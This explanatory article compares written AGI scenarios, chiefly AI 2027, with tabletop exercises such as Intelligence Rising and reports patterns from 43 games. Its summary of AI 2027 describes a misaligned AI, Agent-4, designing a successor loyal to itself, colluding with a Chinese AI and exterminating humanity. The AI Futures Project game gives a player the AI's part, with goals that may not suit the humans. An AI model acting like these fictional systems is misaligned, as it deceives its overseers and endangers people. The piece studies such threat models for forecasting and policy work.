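# Tabletop exercises and wargames as alternatives to written AGI scenarios

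## How written scenarios and played exercises each produce a future

In tabletop exercises and wargames, people play governments, companies or other actors, making their decisions as a situation unfolds. Armed forces have long used them to train officers and explore possible wars. In the past decade, researchers who study advanced AI have also adopted them, mostly to explore the years around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, which affects play. The usual alternative is a written scenario, a detailed account of a possible future whose authors decide what every actor does.

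Strategists use written scenarios and wargames to explore how the White House, the Chinese leadership and the leading AI companies would behave as AGI approached, because they have no past case to study. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known written scenario on the subject, compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but with even less historical record to draw on. *Wargaming for Social Science* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2021) defends wargames on similar grounds, arguing that they give researchers something to observe in political and military domains "often devoid of data".

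*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis to the 1960s and to strategists such as Herman Kahn at RAND, the American research organisation. Analysts were also running games about nuclear catastrophes in that decade. The oil company Shell later made scenario planning famous in business, when it came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

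### AI 2027 and its two endings

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style. The story starts in mid-2025 and soon proceeds month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up the research behind the next one. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying signs but no proof. In October, with DeepCent only two months behind, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using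 Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs later strike a deal at humanity's expense, and in mid-2030 the AI that results from the deal wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, and the United States and China agree on a treaty in 2028. Humans keep control, but for some time that control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

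Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose every side's moves, including the Chinese leadership's orders and the president's replies, and decided whether each order worked. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the exercises did not commit them to a particular plot.

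The two endings were written with different aims, which affects how much a reader can infer from each. The team wrote the race ending first and, by its own account, was not aiming for any particular result. In the slowdown ending, it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, which, according to a footnote, made that ending harder to write. The slowdown ending is therefore poor evidence of what such a committee would do, but better evidence of what five well-informed people think would have to go right. The vote also shows the freedom an author has. A net change of two votes out of ten separates human extinction from a new age of prosperity, and the team could make that change without anyone having to persuade the voters.

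In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which are useful even when any one of them is improbable. The date in the scenario's title is an example. The team has since added a note saying that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

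Critics have mostly objected to the choices. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the race ending gives only one side the powers of advanced AI. He argued that the biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if defenders had technology from the same period. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is deeply pessimistic about AI risk, argued nearly the opposite, that only the race ending was realistic and the slowdown depended on "wildly optimistic miracles". AI 2027 partly supports this objection, since it describes the technical assumptions behind the slowdown as optimistic.

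A dispute like this has no natural end, because a reader who rejects one of the moves can only write a different story. The AI Futures Project invited people to do so, and has done so itself. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from AI 2027 but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it, and changes what happens after the company discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. The result is a new branch, or course that events can take after a decision point, but the same organisation still makes everyone's decisions in it.

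### Kinds of exercise

Played exercises vary widely. *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* (Bartels, 2018) mentions computerised games that explore tactics with junior service members, paper maps and counters for whole theatres of war, and discussions in which senior officials talk through an emerging crisis. Sandia National Laboratories (2018), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, places classic wargames on a spectrum from the seminar to the computerised game. The exercises about AGI are mostly towards the seminar end, where people supply nearly all of the behaviour, and this is partly by design. The game designer Volko Ruhnke regards such games as models that deliberately simplify strategic interaction, and argues that they have an advantage over purely statistical models because humans are good at simulating humans.

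Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort traditional wargames into three types by the time and preparation they take:

- A decision game lasts an hour or two. The organisers give participants a prompt, ask what they would do, and then question them about their reasons. Usually the answers have no effect on what follows. Where they do have one, the organisers have generally written the possible continuations in advance, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book.
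- A tabletop exercise lasts hours and takes more preparation. Participants in assigned roles respond to an unfolding situation, and a single facilitator can often run the whole thing.
- A multi-day wargame can go on for more than a week and takes anywhere from months to over a year to plan. It needs a staff of facilitators, adjudicators and note-takers. In exchange it can represent complicated interactions more faithfully than the shorter forms.

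The term "tabletop exercise" covers two formats, and the difference is important for AGI exercises. Some are also wargames, in which players compete or oppose one another and their decisions change what happens next. In others, the organisers present a fixed series of events, and the players discuss what to do but cannot change the course of the story. Only a wargame can reach an outcome that its designers did not write. A fixed exercise is better suited to comparing how different groups respond to the same facts.

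The term "matrix game" refers to a way of settling results, whatever the game's length. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use it for games in which a table of values helps to score an action based on the resources a player has or commits. Many wargamers use the term for a looser format based on argument. Future of Security's teaching slides, *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, describe a similar procedure. A player states an action and argues why it should work. Someone else argues why it might fail, an umpire decides what happens, and the umpire or facilitator then updates the situation for everybody.

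### Free play, adjudication and injects

In free role-play, participants have little more than a role and a situation. The handbook *Policy Games for Strategic Management* contrasts this with the more formal policy exercise, in which the designer adds a scenario, set steps for the players and operators, and physical materials such as boards and cards. An exercise can move from one form to the other. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, began as free role-play and gained turns, budgets and a chart of possible technologies in 2019.

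Free play lets participants try something the designer never considered, which many people consider the main reason to hold a game. But somebody has to decide on the spot whether the idea works. Rules make that decision easier and make runs (complete playings of the game) easier to compare, but they also build in the designer's beliefs. Under a rule that doubling the computing budget doubles the speed of research, every run will show that effect, so it would be a mistake to count it as a finding.

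Adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions. If the team playing a government announces that it will sabotage a foreign data centre, the facilitator might compare the two sides' scores for cyber power, roll dice, rely on personal judgement, or set odds by judgement and then roll. Chance can also settle facts about the world that no player controls. Steven Adler, who played the AI system in an exercise based on AI 2027, rolled dice at the start to determine his character's values, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues had to choose the AI's values themselves in the written version.

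Organisers who want more objectivity, or who think players might distrust the facilitator, can appoint a white cell of one or more people whose explicit role is to adjudicate. The white cell is neutral between the teams, but its rulings depend heavily on its members' opinions about questions with no track record, such as how quickly AI research can go or how easily a state can break into a secure site. The Future of Security slides list weak adjudication, with outcomes that feel arbitrary or automatic, among the common failures of wargame design, and recommend trained umpires and a structured procedure. Such a procedure makes rulings more consistent, but it cannot make them correct when nobody knows the right answer.

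Organisers also introduce events of their own, called injects, such as a leaked memo or a blackout, whatever the players have done. According to *Policy Games for Strategic Management*, everyone usually receives the same short story at the start, further events and details arrive with each cycle of play, and complex games can present several problems at once. Injects keep up the pace and ensure that players face the question the sponsor cares about. But each one settles something that the players might have settled differently, so an exercise made up entirely of injects is close to a written scenario with pauses for discussion.

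### What an exercise is for

The right mix of rules, judgement and injects depends on what the organisers want from the game. Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming specialist at RAND, distinguished four types of policy game in 2020, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The AI examples here are invented.

- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may develop. A designer might seat chip engineers, diplomats and intelligence officers together and see where their pictures of an AI race conflict.
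- Alternative conditions games examine how decisions change when circumstances change. One group might play with a reliable means of verifying an AI treaty, and another without it.
- Innovation games look for options that break with the status quo, for example a new way for two rival companies to share safety research.
- Evaluation games judge what participants do against a normative standard. A government could use one to check whether officials follow its emergency plan for an AI system that has escaped control.

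Different types of game support different claims. If teams with treaty verification cooperate more than teams without it, the designer has some evidence about verification, provided there were enough teams and they were otherwise alike. Such evidence is scarce because organisers rarely repeat a game under the same starting conditions. More modestly, a single system exploration game can reveal what a set of experts believe and where they disagree. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published on the defence-policy site War on the Rocks, Bartels similarly warned sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. In a later piece for the same site, she treated games as one step among several. For example, an office might use a game to pick out promising technologies, then model the best candidates by other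 means.

All four of these types collect information, but many games exist to teach their players. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists teaching as one of the three main uses of wargames, alongside exploration and analysis. A teacher who wants students to feel how an arms race escalates has good reason to steer them towards escalation. The same steering would spoil a research game, because the organisers would be recording the effects of their own steering. AGI exercises often try to both teach and collect information. Intelligence Rising, for instance, is primarily a teaching game, but its facilitators have also published lessons from what the players did.

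Even a well-run research game is a poor way to forecast. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, hold that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis, and that they are valuable because they show how and why players reached a particular outcome. They also think the field needs to get better at comparing many games to find patterns. A written scenario can be explicitly predictive, as AI 2027 is. It also gives reasons for its outcome, but these come from its authors rather than from players.

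### A stolen model, written and played

In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent nearly catches up with its American rival, OpenBrain, with the help of a stolen model. Chinese leaders order their spies to take the model, Agent-2, in February 2027. The theft succeeds, but a monitoring system detects the transfer. The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a hardened site cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By the autumn DeepCent is two months behind, and this gap becomes the main argument against taking OpenBrain's newer system, Agent-4, out of use.

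At each of these points, the writers had to decide what an actor would do and whether it would work before they could go on. They had time to do this thoroughly. Their account of the theft specifies about 25 servers, each leaking roughly 4% of the model, and the whole operation taking less than two hours. No team in a tabletop exercise could work out that much between turns. The writers could also revise an earlier month if a later one stopped making sense. But the same people wrote both Beijing's order to steal the model and Washington's response, so they knew both governments' plans even when they imagined each government ignorant of the other's.

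Now give the situation to four teams, two playing states and two playing companies, under the turn structure that Intelligence Rising uses. Every team commits to its actions before it learns what the others are doing that turn, and it may keep some of them secret. The facilitator then resolves everything together. One turn might go like this:

- The American company's players fear a second theft. They take their best model offline for a security overhaul and tell nobody, including their own government.
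- The American government's players assume that the company is still working at full speed. They order a cyberattack on the rival's data centre to protect the lead.
- The Chinese government's players do not trust a stolen system that they only half understand. They send a private offer of talks.
- The Chinese company's players know nothing about the offer. They announce that they will release their model to the public next month.

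Each move is reasonable given what that team could see, but together they produce a position that nobody chose. The Chinese government's offer of talks coincides with an attack meant to protect a lead that the American company has just stopped extending. In the next turn, the Chinese government's players have to decide whether the attack was the answer to their offer. If each of the four teams had only three options, one turn would allow 81 combinations and two turns 6,561. A writer could have thought of this combination, but would have needed a reason to look for it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to run Cold War crisis games, thought the main case for gaming was that a person, however careful their analysis, cannot list the moves that would never occur to them.

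A single run of a game follows one path, so it is no better a sample of possible futures than a single story. The facilitator also keeps much of the author's control over what happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues decided that sabotage against a hardened site would fail. A facilitator who shares their view of hardened sites will rule the same way in a game, whatever the players intended.

For any future of this kind, written or played, readers can therefore ask who chose the moves, who decided what the moves achieved, and what record exists of how it happened. People outside the room need that record to check the answers to the first two questions. A published scenario is its own record, and readers can compare its dated claims with events, though it omits discarded drafts. In a game, the players explain their reasons aloud, and those reasons are lost unless somebody writes them down. Outsiders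 often have to rely on an after-action report, the organisers' own account of what happened and what they concluded from it. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data so that other researchers can examine them directly.

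## Intelligence Rising: the rules and what recurred in 43 games

Most games of Intelligence Rising build towards radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's most advanced level of AI, whose effects would be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The designers have run the game for students, think tanks, insurers and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their published lessons from 43 of those games, and they describe their study as the first to report results from using games to explore the future of AI.

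### From a three-person role-play to a structured game

The game began at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that closed in 2024. In July 2017, two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin, who was visiting from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The session had three players and "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's own history of the project.

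Avin spent the next two years developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events from this period, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players usually chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and defence ministries to weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator to help decide what players' actions achieved. The designers wanted realistic play without excessive caution, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. If everyone always chose the most likely move, the game would contain far fewer surprises than the real world.

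These early games varied widely. In one, three players took the parts of the American, Chinese and EU presidents. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a population mostly content because of a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan to send 10,000 people to Mars. Somebody had also built AGI, and informed sources put the chance that it was safe anywhere from 25% to 75%. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across games that had so little in common.

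In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day design workshop and turned the role-play into the first structured version of Intelligence Rising. It had eight roles: the American and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. The designers had tried other kinds of team in the free-form games and found that actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few options and rarely changed the outcome.

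A second workshop followed in February 2020. The game then moved online because of the pandemic, and testing began in April using shared slides and the chat service Discord. The online version added formal conditions for winning and losing and simplified the chart of technologies. Its core rules changed little until 2024, even after in-person games resumed in 2022. Facilitators found that players in the same room paid more attention and came up with more creative actions, but did not think this directly affected the stories that emerged.

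The next big change came in 2023, when the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded every game that used it, so the patterns below come from games played under the older rules.

### How a game works

A game has four teams, usually of two or three players each. One plays the United States, one plays China, one plays an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and one plays a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Most sessions last around four hours, including the introduction and the discussion afterwards.

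Each team has scores for four resources. Hard power covers military action. Soft power covers persuasion, legislation and influence over world events. Cyber power covers hacking and defending against it. Budget pays for hiring and strengthening the other three. Each team also has "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power combined.

A turn goes through these steps:

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private, with anyone they like.
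2. Each team commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. It can propose anything, from a tax on data centres to an invasion, but at least one of the two must be public.
3. Each team assigns all of its AI talent to basic research or to new products and capabilities. It can keep this secret too.
4. The facilitator resolves everything together, usually by rolling six-sided dice on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. Teams learn the results of their secret moves privately.
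5. The facilitator updates the scores and describes what the past two years have done to the world.

The limit of two policy actions makes a government's attention scarce. If it uses one to try to win an election, it has only one left for everything else, including AI.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of what a team must discover before it can work on something more advanced. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Discoveries unlock products and capabilities that change the scores. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce the game to new players, a general language model adds one point of talent, a text-completion product built on it adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of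 soft power. Safety research is also on the tree, so it competes with other research for talent.

The fourth and last level offers two kinds of RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals on its own. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together do what a general one could.

Many AI applications also create "concerns", harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can use actions to reduce. Unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower global stability, which starts at 7 on a 10-point track. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, it has fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

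Some rules apply only to particular actors or situations. The United States holds an election every two turns. The facilitator rolls dice for the result, taking into account factors such as the economy, unrest over lost jobs and foreign interference. To nationalise a company, the American government has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. If the teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may use a defection check, asking each party in secret whether it is complying or trying to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put more effort into verification when they wrote the treaty.

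A team wins by getting one of its four resources three points above the next highest and keeping that lead for a full turn, or by developing AGI or CAIS safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops one of these systems without sufficient safety measures. A final dice roll normally settles whether a system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but facilitators have differed somewhat in how they judge those odds.

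### One turn with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. It is the fourth turn, global stability is at 4, and an election is due at the end of the turn.

| Team | Soft power | Hard power | Cyber power | Budget | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Alphabet | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Tencent | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

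During the negotiations, Alphabet's players urge both governments to take AI safety more seriously. Then the teams write down their moves.

- The United States announces a jobs programme to help the president's party in the election, and more visas for AI researchers.
- China announces an international conference on AI safety. In secret, it expands its hacking force to gain a point of cyber power.
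- Alphabet announces a safety pledge and a recruitment drive. In secret, it puts three of its five points of talent into a third-level technology.
- Tencent announces university scholarships. In secret, it uses its three points of cyber power to break into Alphabet's research servers.

Suppose the facilitator lets each team roll one die for each point of talent or power it commits, and one success is enough. Alphabet rolls 1, 4 and 6 and makes its discovery. Tencent rolls 2, 5 and 3 and copies it. China commits two points to its expansion, rolls 5 and 2, and reaches a cyber power of 7. The jobs programme fails, and the president's party loses the election. Nobody has responded to a wave of AI-assisted fraud, so stability drops to 3.

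China's cyber power is now three points above the United States', and China wins the game if it keeps that lead through the next turn. The new American president has two actions to stop it. Alphabet's players think only they have the new technology, and will plan their next move on that basis.

The outcome here depended as much on the dice as on the players' decisions. Three dice produce at least one success about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), and two dice about 56%. All three secret moves would succeed only about 28% of the time. If the same players made the same choices again, they would most likely get a different outcome.

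### How the facilitators' recollections became a study

The 43 games ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. Most players already knew something about AI and its risks, and many worked in the field or were training to.

The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation, an organised way of drawing out what experts know. The group first agreed on three questions: what policymakers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept coming up, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. To refresh their memories, Saeri gave each facilitator a document compiled from the forms they had filled in after games, though only 17 of the 43 games had such forms. The three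 facilitators each wrote a list of answers alone, then met to group their answers on virtual sticky notes, name the groups and discuss them.

For the second question, this produced twelve groups of recurring patterns. Because the three wrote their lists separately, one person's memory was less likely to shape the others'. But they had designed the game together and swapped lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. They also mostly report frequencies in words such as "most games" or "quite a few", which give a rough idea of how common each pattern is but cannot support a comparison between, say, games with university students and games with staff of AI companies.

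### Theft, secrecy and the companies' safety talk

Theft of AI research was among the most common events in the games. Teams stole trained models or the algorithms behind them, usually by hacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give one example in which the Chinese government secretly gets into Alphabet's systems to monitor and copy its research, and another in which the US government and Microsoft jointly attack a secret Tencent project to build RTAI. States also used older methods, such as bribing employees of Western companies.

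Players who had not protected their systems often discovered near the end that a rival had everything they had spent the game working towards. Late in the game, it was surprisingly common for one side to lead in AI research and the other in cyber power. The research leader then had a strong reason to fear theft, and even when companies and governments pooled their defences, an attack could succeed on a good roll.

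The facilitators also thought that building up cyber power could destabilise a game more than building up military force. They suggest this is because a team can build up its hacking capacity in secret, while armies grow in public. Many players seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one, which would make them quicker to launch one.

Companies also behaved differently in public and in private on safety. Their players spent a good deal of time persuading both their own government and the rival one that AI safety was important, but in private they often put off paying for it. Those aiming for RTAI assigned most of their talent to making their AI more capable. As they neared the last level, they rushed to do the missing safety research or tried to get governments and competitors to share the cost. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the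 most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, but continues to advance it in secret.

The dice rules partly explain why players are tempted to put new technology ahead of safety. Under the rule from the example turn, a company that puts all five of its talent points into a new technology has an 87% chance of getting it that turn. If it moves two of those points to safety, the chance falls to 70%, and its rivals benefit from its caution without giving up any of their own talent points. Safety research in the game, as in many discussions of real AI, is partly a common good that each developer would prefer somebody else to provide.

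### Blocs, elections and Taiwan

Teams tended to ally by nationality. The Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu often acted as one. Their players spent most of their turns at the same table planning moves together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. The US government team typically spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies. The companies usually sided with the government in the end, but often asked for something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did.

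Governments usually tried to get more direct control as RTAI came closer. China could nationalise a company fairly easily, and sometimes gained a decisive lead in cyber power by doing so. The United States more often settled for a public-private partnership, in which the companies tended to keep the final say over deploying RTAI while the state provided military protection. This difference comes partly from the rules, which require extra checks for an American nationalisation.

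The facilitators considered most government policy too slow. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data protection when companies were already pursuing mass automation or RTAI, and few came up with regulation that stayed relevant for long. The designers had partly built in this pattern too, since they set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Early success did not always last, which is a less obvious observation. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other priorities.

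Elections made the American team less consistent. In the turns before a vote, it sometimes used its actions purely to help its own party. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other states could no longer rely on earlier agreements, and that such games tended to end badly. How disruptive the change was depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators also observe that even American players were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties. The result therefore reflects these players' expectations of a Republican president and is weak evidence about what a real one would do.

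Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. In around a third of the more recent games, computing power was China's main reason for acting against the island, and the Chinese military seized the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. This set American companies back considerably, and in some games it helped China, if China could restart production. But the facilitators did not think Taiwan usually decided the outcome. Losing the chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made everyone more suspicious of each other.

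### Attacks, broken treaties and shared finishes

The most dangerous moment tended to come when one side was close to getting RTAI. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from getting there first. For example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or at least steal the result. Other attacks used conventional forces, and a few games included nuclear weapons. According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, killed people, set back safety research, and gave everyone still in the race a reason to deploy in a hurry.

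An attack like this can look reasonable to the team that launches it. If RTAI gives its owner a decisive advantage over every other state, and no treaty limits how the owner uses it, the runner-up may expect to lose its independence if its rival succeeds. It may then prefer even a very risky attack to doing nothing. It also has little time, because it can only stop the leader before deployment.

Players often tried to negotiate, but usually late, and talks in the last turns rarely produced terms that satisfied both governments. Players agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly in only a few games, and defection was common in those. When the facilitator secretly asked the parties whether they were complying, usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was cheating. Such teams have the most to gain from cheating, because they have a realistic chance of finishing before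 anyone finds out.

Races also frequently ended in a tie, with several teams reaching RTAI on the final turn. This could happen, for instance, because a basic breakthrough had become public and all of them could build on it. Each team then made its own safety roll, and if any system was unsafe, the story ended badly for everyone, including teams that had been careful. To take invented odds again, if three teams each have an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three are safe is only 51%.

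The best endings came when governments recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on treaties with strict verification. Even these games were typically decided by a final roll of the dice. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. This often made the ending safer but did not guarantee a good one.

### No team delayed deployment

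In almost all games, when a team was ready to deploy RTAI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option to wait. No team in the 43 games chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players had backgrounds where such concerns were familiar and teams playing AI companies had made speeches about safety earlier in the same games.

The finding covers only delays in deploying a finished system because of imminent safety concerns. Some games ended before that point because a team gained a decisive lead in power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many teams faced the choice, so the finding cannot be counted as 43 refusals out of 43.

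It is also compatible with another of their observations, that games often went better when players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS. Players can be willing to pause early and still never delay deployment, because the two decisions come at different times. In an earlier pause, players have time to check whether AI systems are safe, and the advantage they give up is still some way off. A team that delays deployment gives up a victory that is one dice roll away, perhaps while a rival prepares to make the same roll.

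Suppose that two companies have RTAI ready in the final turn, and that each system has an independent 80% chance of being safe. If both companies deploy, there is a 64% chance that both systems are safe. If one company waits, the only deployed system has an 80% chance of being safe, but the company that waited cannot win by deploying its own. Waiting therefore makes sense only for players who care more about the imagined world than about winning. Because the game often ends there, a player who waits may also have no later chance to win. A real company with another year ahead of it would be less likely to lose for good by waiting.

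These results don't show that earlier pauses caused the better endings. Groups that agree to pause may be more cooperative from the start, and might have done well anyway. The facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Still, their observation suggests that a pause would have the best chance early, before anyone has a finished system to give up. The teams that paused in these games did so at that stage, whereas AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on a committee taking a suspect system out of use when a rival is only two months behind.

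### How the facilitators changed their minds

After years of running the game, all three facilitators were more worried about an AI race, and especially about a war started by a state that feared losing it. They also came to think that information and lobbying would not be enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, because they had seen players who understood the risks still follow the incentives of their roles. They concluded that those incentives had to change.

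The most striking change in the facilitators' views was that they became more accepting over time of the idea of China "winning" an AI race, although they live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Their main reason was that players usually portrayed the Chinese government as putting a high priority on AI systems that did what their developers intended. Players also portrayed it as at least as careful as the American government, and both governments as more responsible than the companies. As a result, when China won, the teams had often reduced the risk from unsafe AI as far as they could. The facilitators added the important condition that an agreement should protect the autonomy of Western states. They thought the West would be far better off losing the race but keeping its independence and values than suffering a global catastrophe.

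This is weak evidence about China. Most of the players were European or American, and the facilitators say such players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. They also doubt that players who felt confident in a role played it more accurately. Players may have portrayed Beijing as steady and responsible because that was how they saw China, or because the Chinese team had no elections to distract it. The argument about autonomy depends less on how accurately anyone played a Chinese official, because it rests on a fear that either side could have.

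On this argument, safe RTAI is not enough for a good ending if the other side expects it to bring permanent domination. The facilitators often saw games end badly even though the leading team had done excellent safety work, because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent a rival's values from being locked in. They therefore came to see guarantees of autonomy, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical whenever a single RTAI system is likely to dominate. Both sides would have to accept that a form of government they oppose could last indefinitely.

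They are not confident that states could write such a guarantee. Suppose China promises to let Western states build their own RTAI if it gets RTAI first. Once China has it, little would stop it from changing its mind. The parties might build technical limits into the AI system to hold China to the promise, but each would then have to inspect the other's most sensitive national security project, which would take unprecedented cooperation. A guarantee would also have to deal with existing disputes, such as those over Taiwan and the two Koreas, and with states like Russia that are trying to take territory. And if China allowed the West to use only Chinese systems, those systems might come with Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance.

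The facilitators also no longer expect states and companies to contribute equally to shared safety research, but they think sharing arrangements are worth having even if some members take more than they give. Without them, some developers would reach RTAI far behind others in safety, with no time to catch up.

The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly for drama and partly so that the politics would still look familiar when RTAI arrived. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed this as a limitation and said they pointed it out to players after every game. By 2024 the facilitators thought the accelerated pace had been surprisingly accurate. They all expected the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, but wavered on whether it would be better.

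### The game since the study

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admitted that the older game had concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while smaller start-ups were producing much of the most innovative AI. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, teams could play companies such as OpenAI or its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, and larger groups could add Google or another company. A full game took four to five hours, and an abbreviated version took about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to run it for officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

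CSER lists five forms of the game: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game and two free-form versions, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, manages them. Players have also made their own variants. *AGI development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simplified version with secret goals for each team and a fifth team that plays the AI safety research community.

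The policy tree could affect the patterns more than any change in the cast. The facilitators had found that government players struggled to think of effective regulation, and a ready-made set of policies might help. If governments in the newer games still act too late, a lack of ideas becomes a less likely explanation and the pressures of the race a more likely one. The designers have also been surveying players before and after games, which may show how far the experience changes what people believe about AI. In 2024 the facilitators had only their own impressions, which were that players often left with a stronger sense that transformative AI was possible and less confidence in their own predictions.

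## The AI Futures Project's exercise: playing on from AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person plays the AI from the first round, whereas nobody plays it in Intelligence Rising. The AI's goals may or may not suit the humans, and its player can bargain with the other players and advise them.

### Starting in April 2027

The exercise starts partway through the AI 2027 story, in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. Research is accelerating on both sides, and the players decide what happens next.

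According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The team had run it more than 30 times when it wrote the page, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. In the game Adler describes, a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. The US president had a chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Other roles include China and the head of the leading AI company, and at least one game had a player for Europe. Each round lasts about 30 minutes and covers a few months.

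AI improves at the speed forecast in AI 2027, whereas in Intelligence Rising players have to make discoveries for it to improve. The players decide who controls the AI, what they use it for and whether to try to stop it. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, largely because the timetable has it arrive within the four-hour session unless somebody halts the research.

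The team chose April 2027 because it considers this the last point in its scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before anyone automates research engineering, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough soon to keep China out. After that point, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, which are harder to predict and so more interesting to play.

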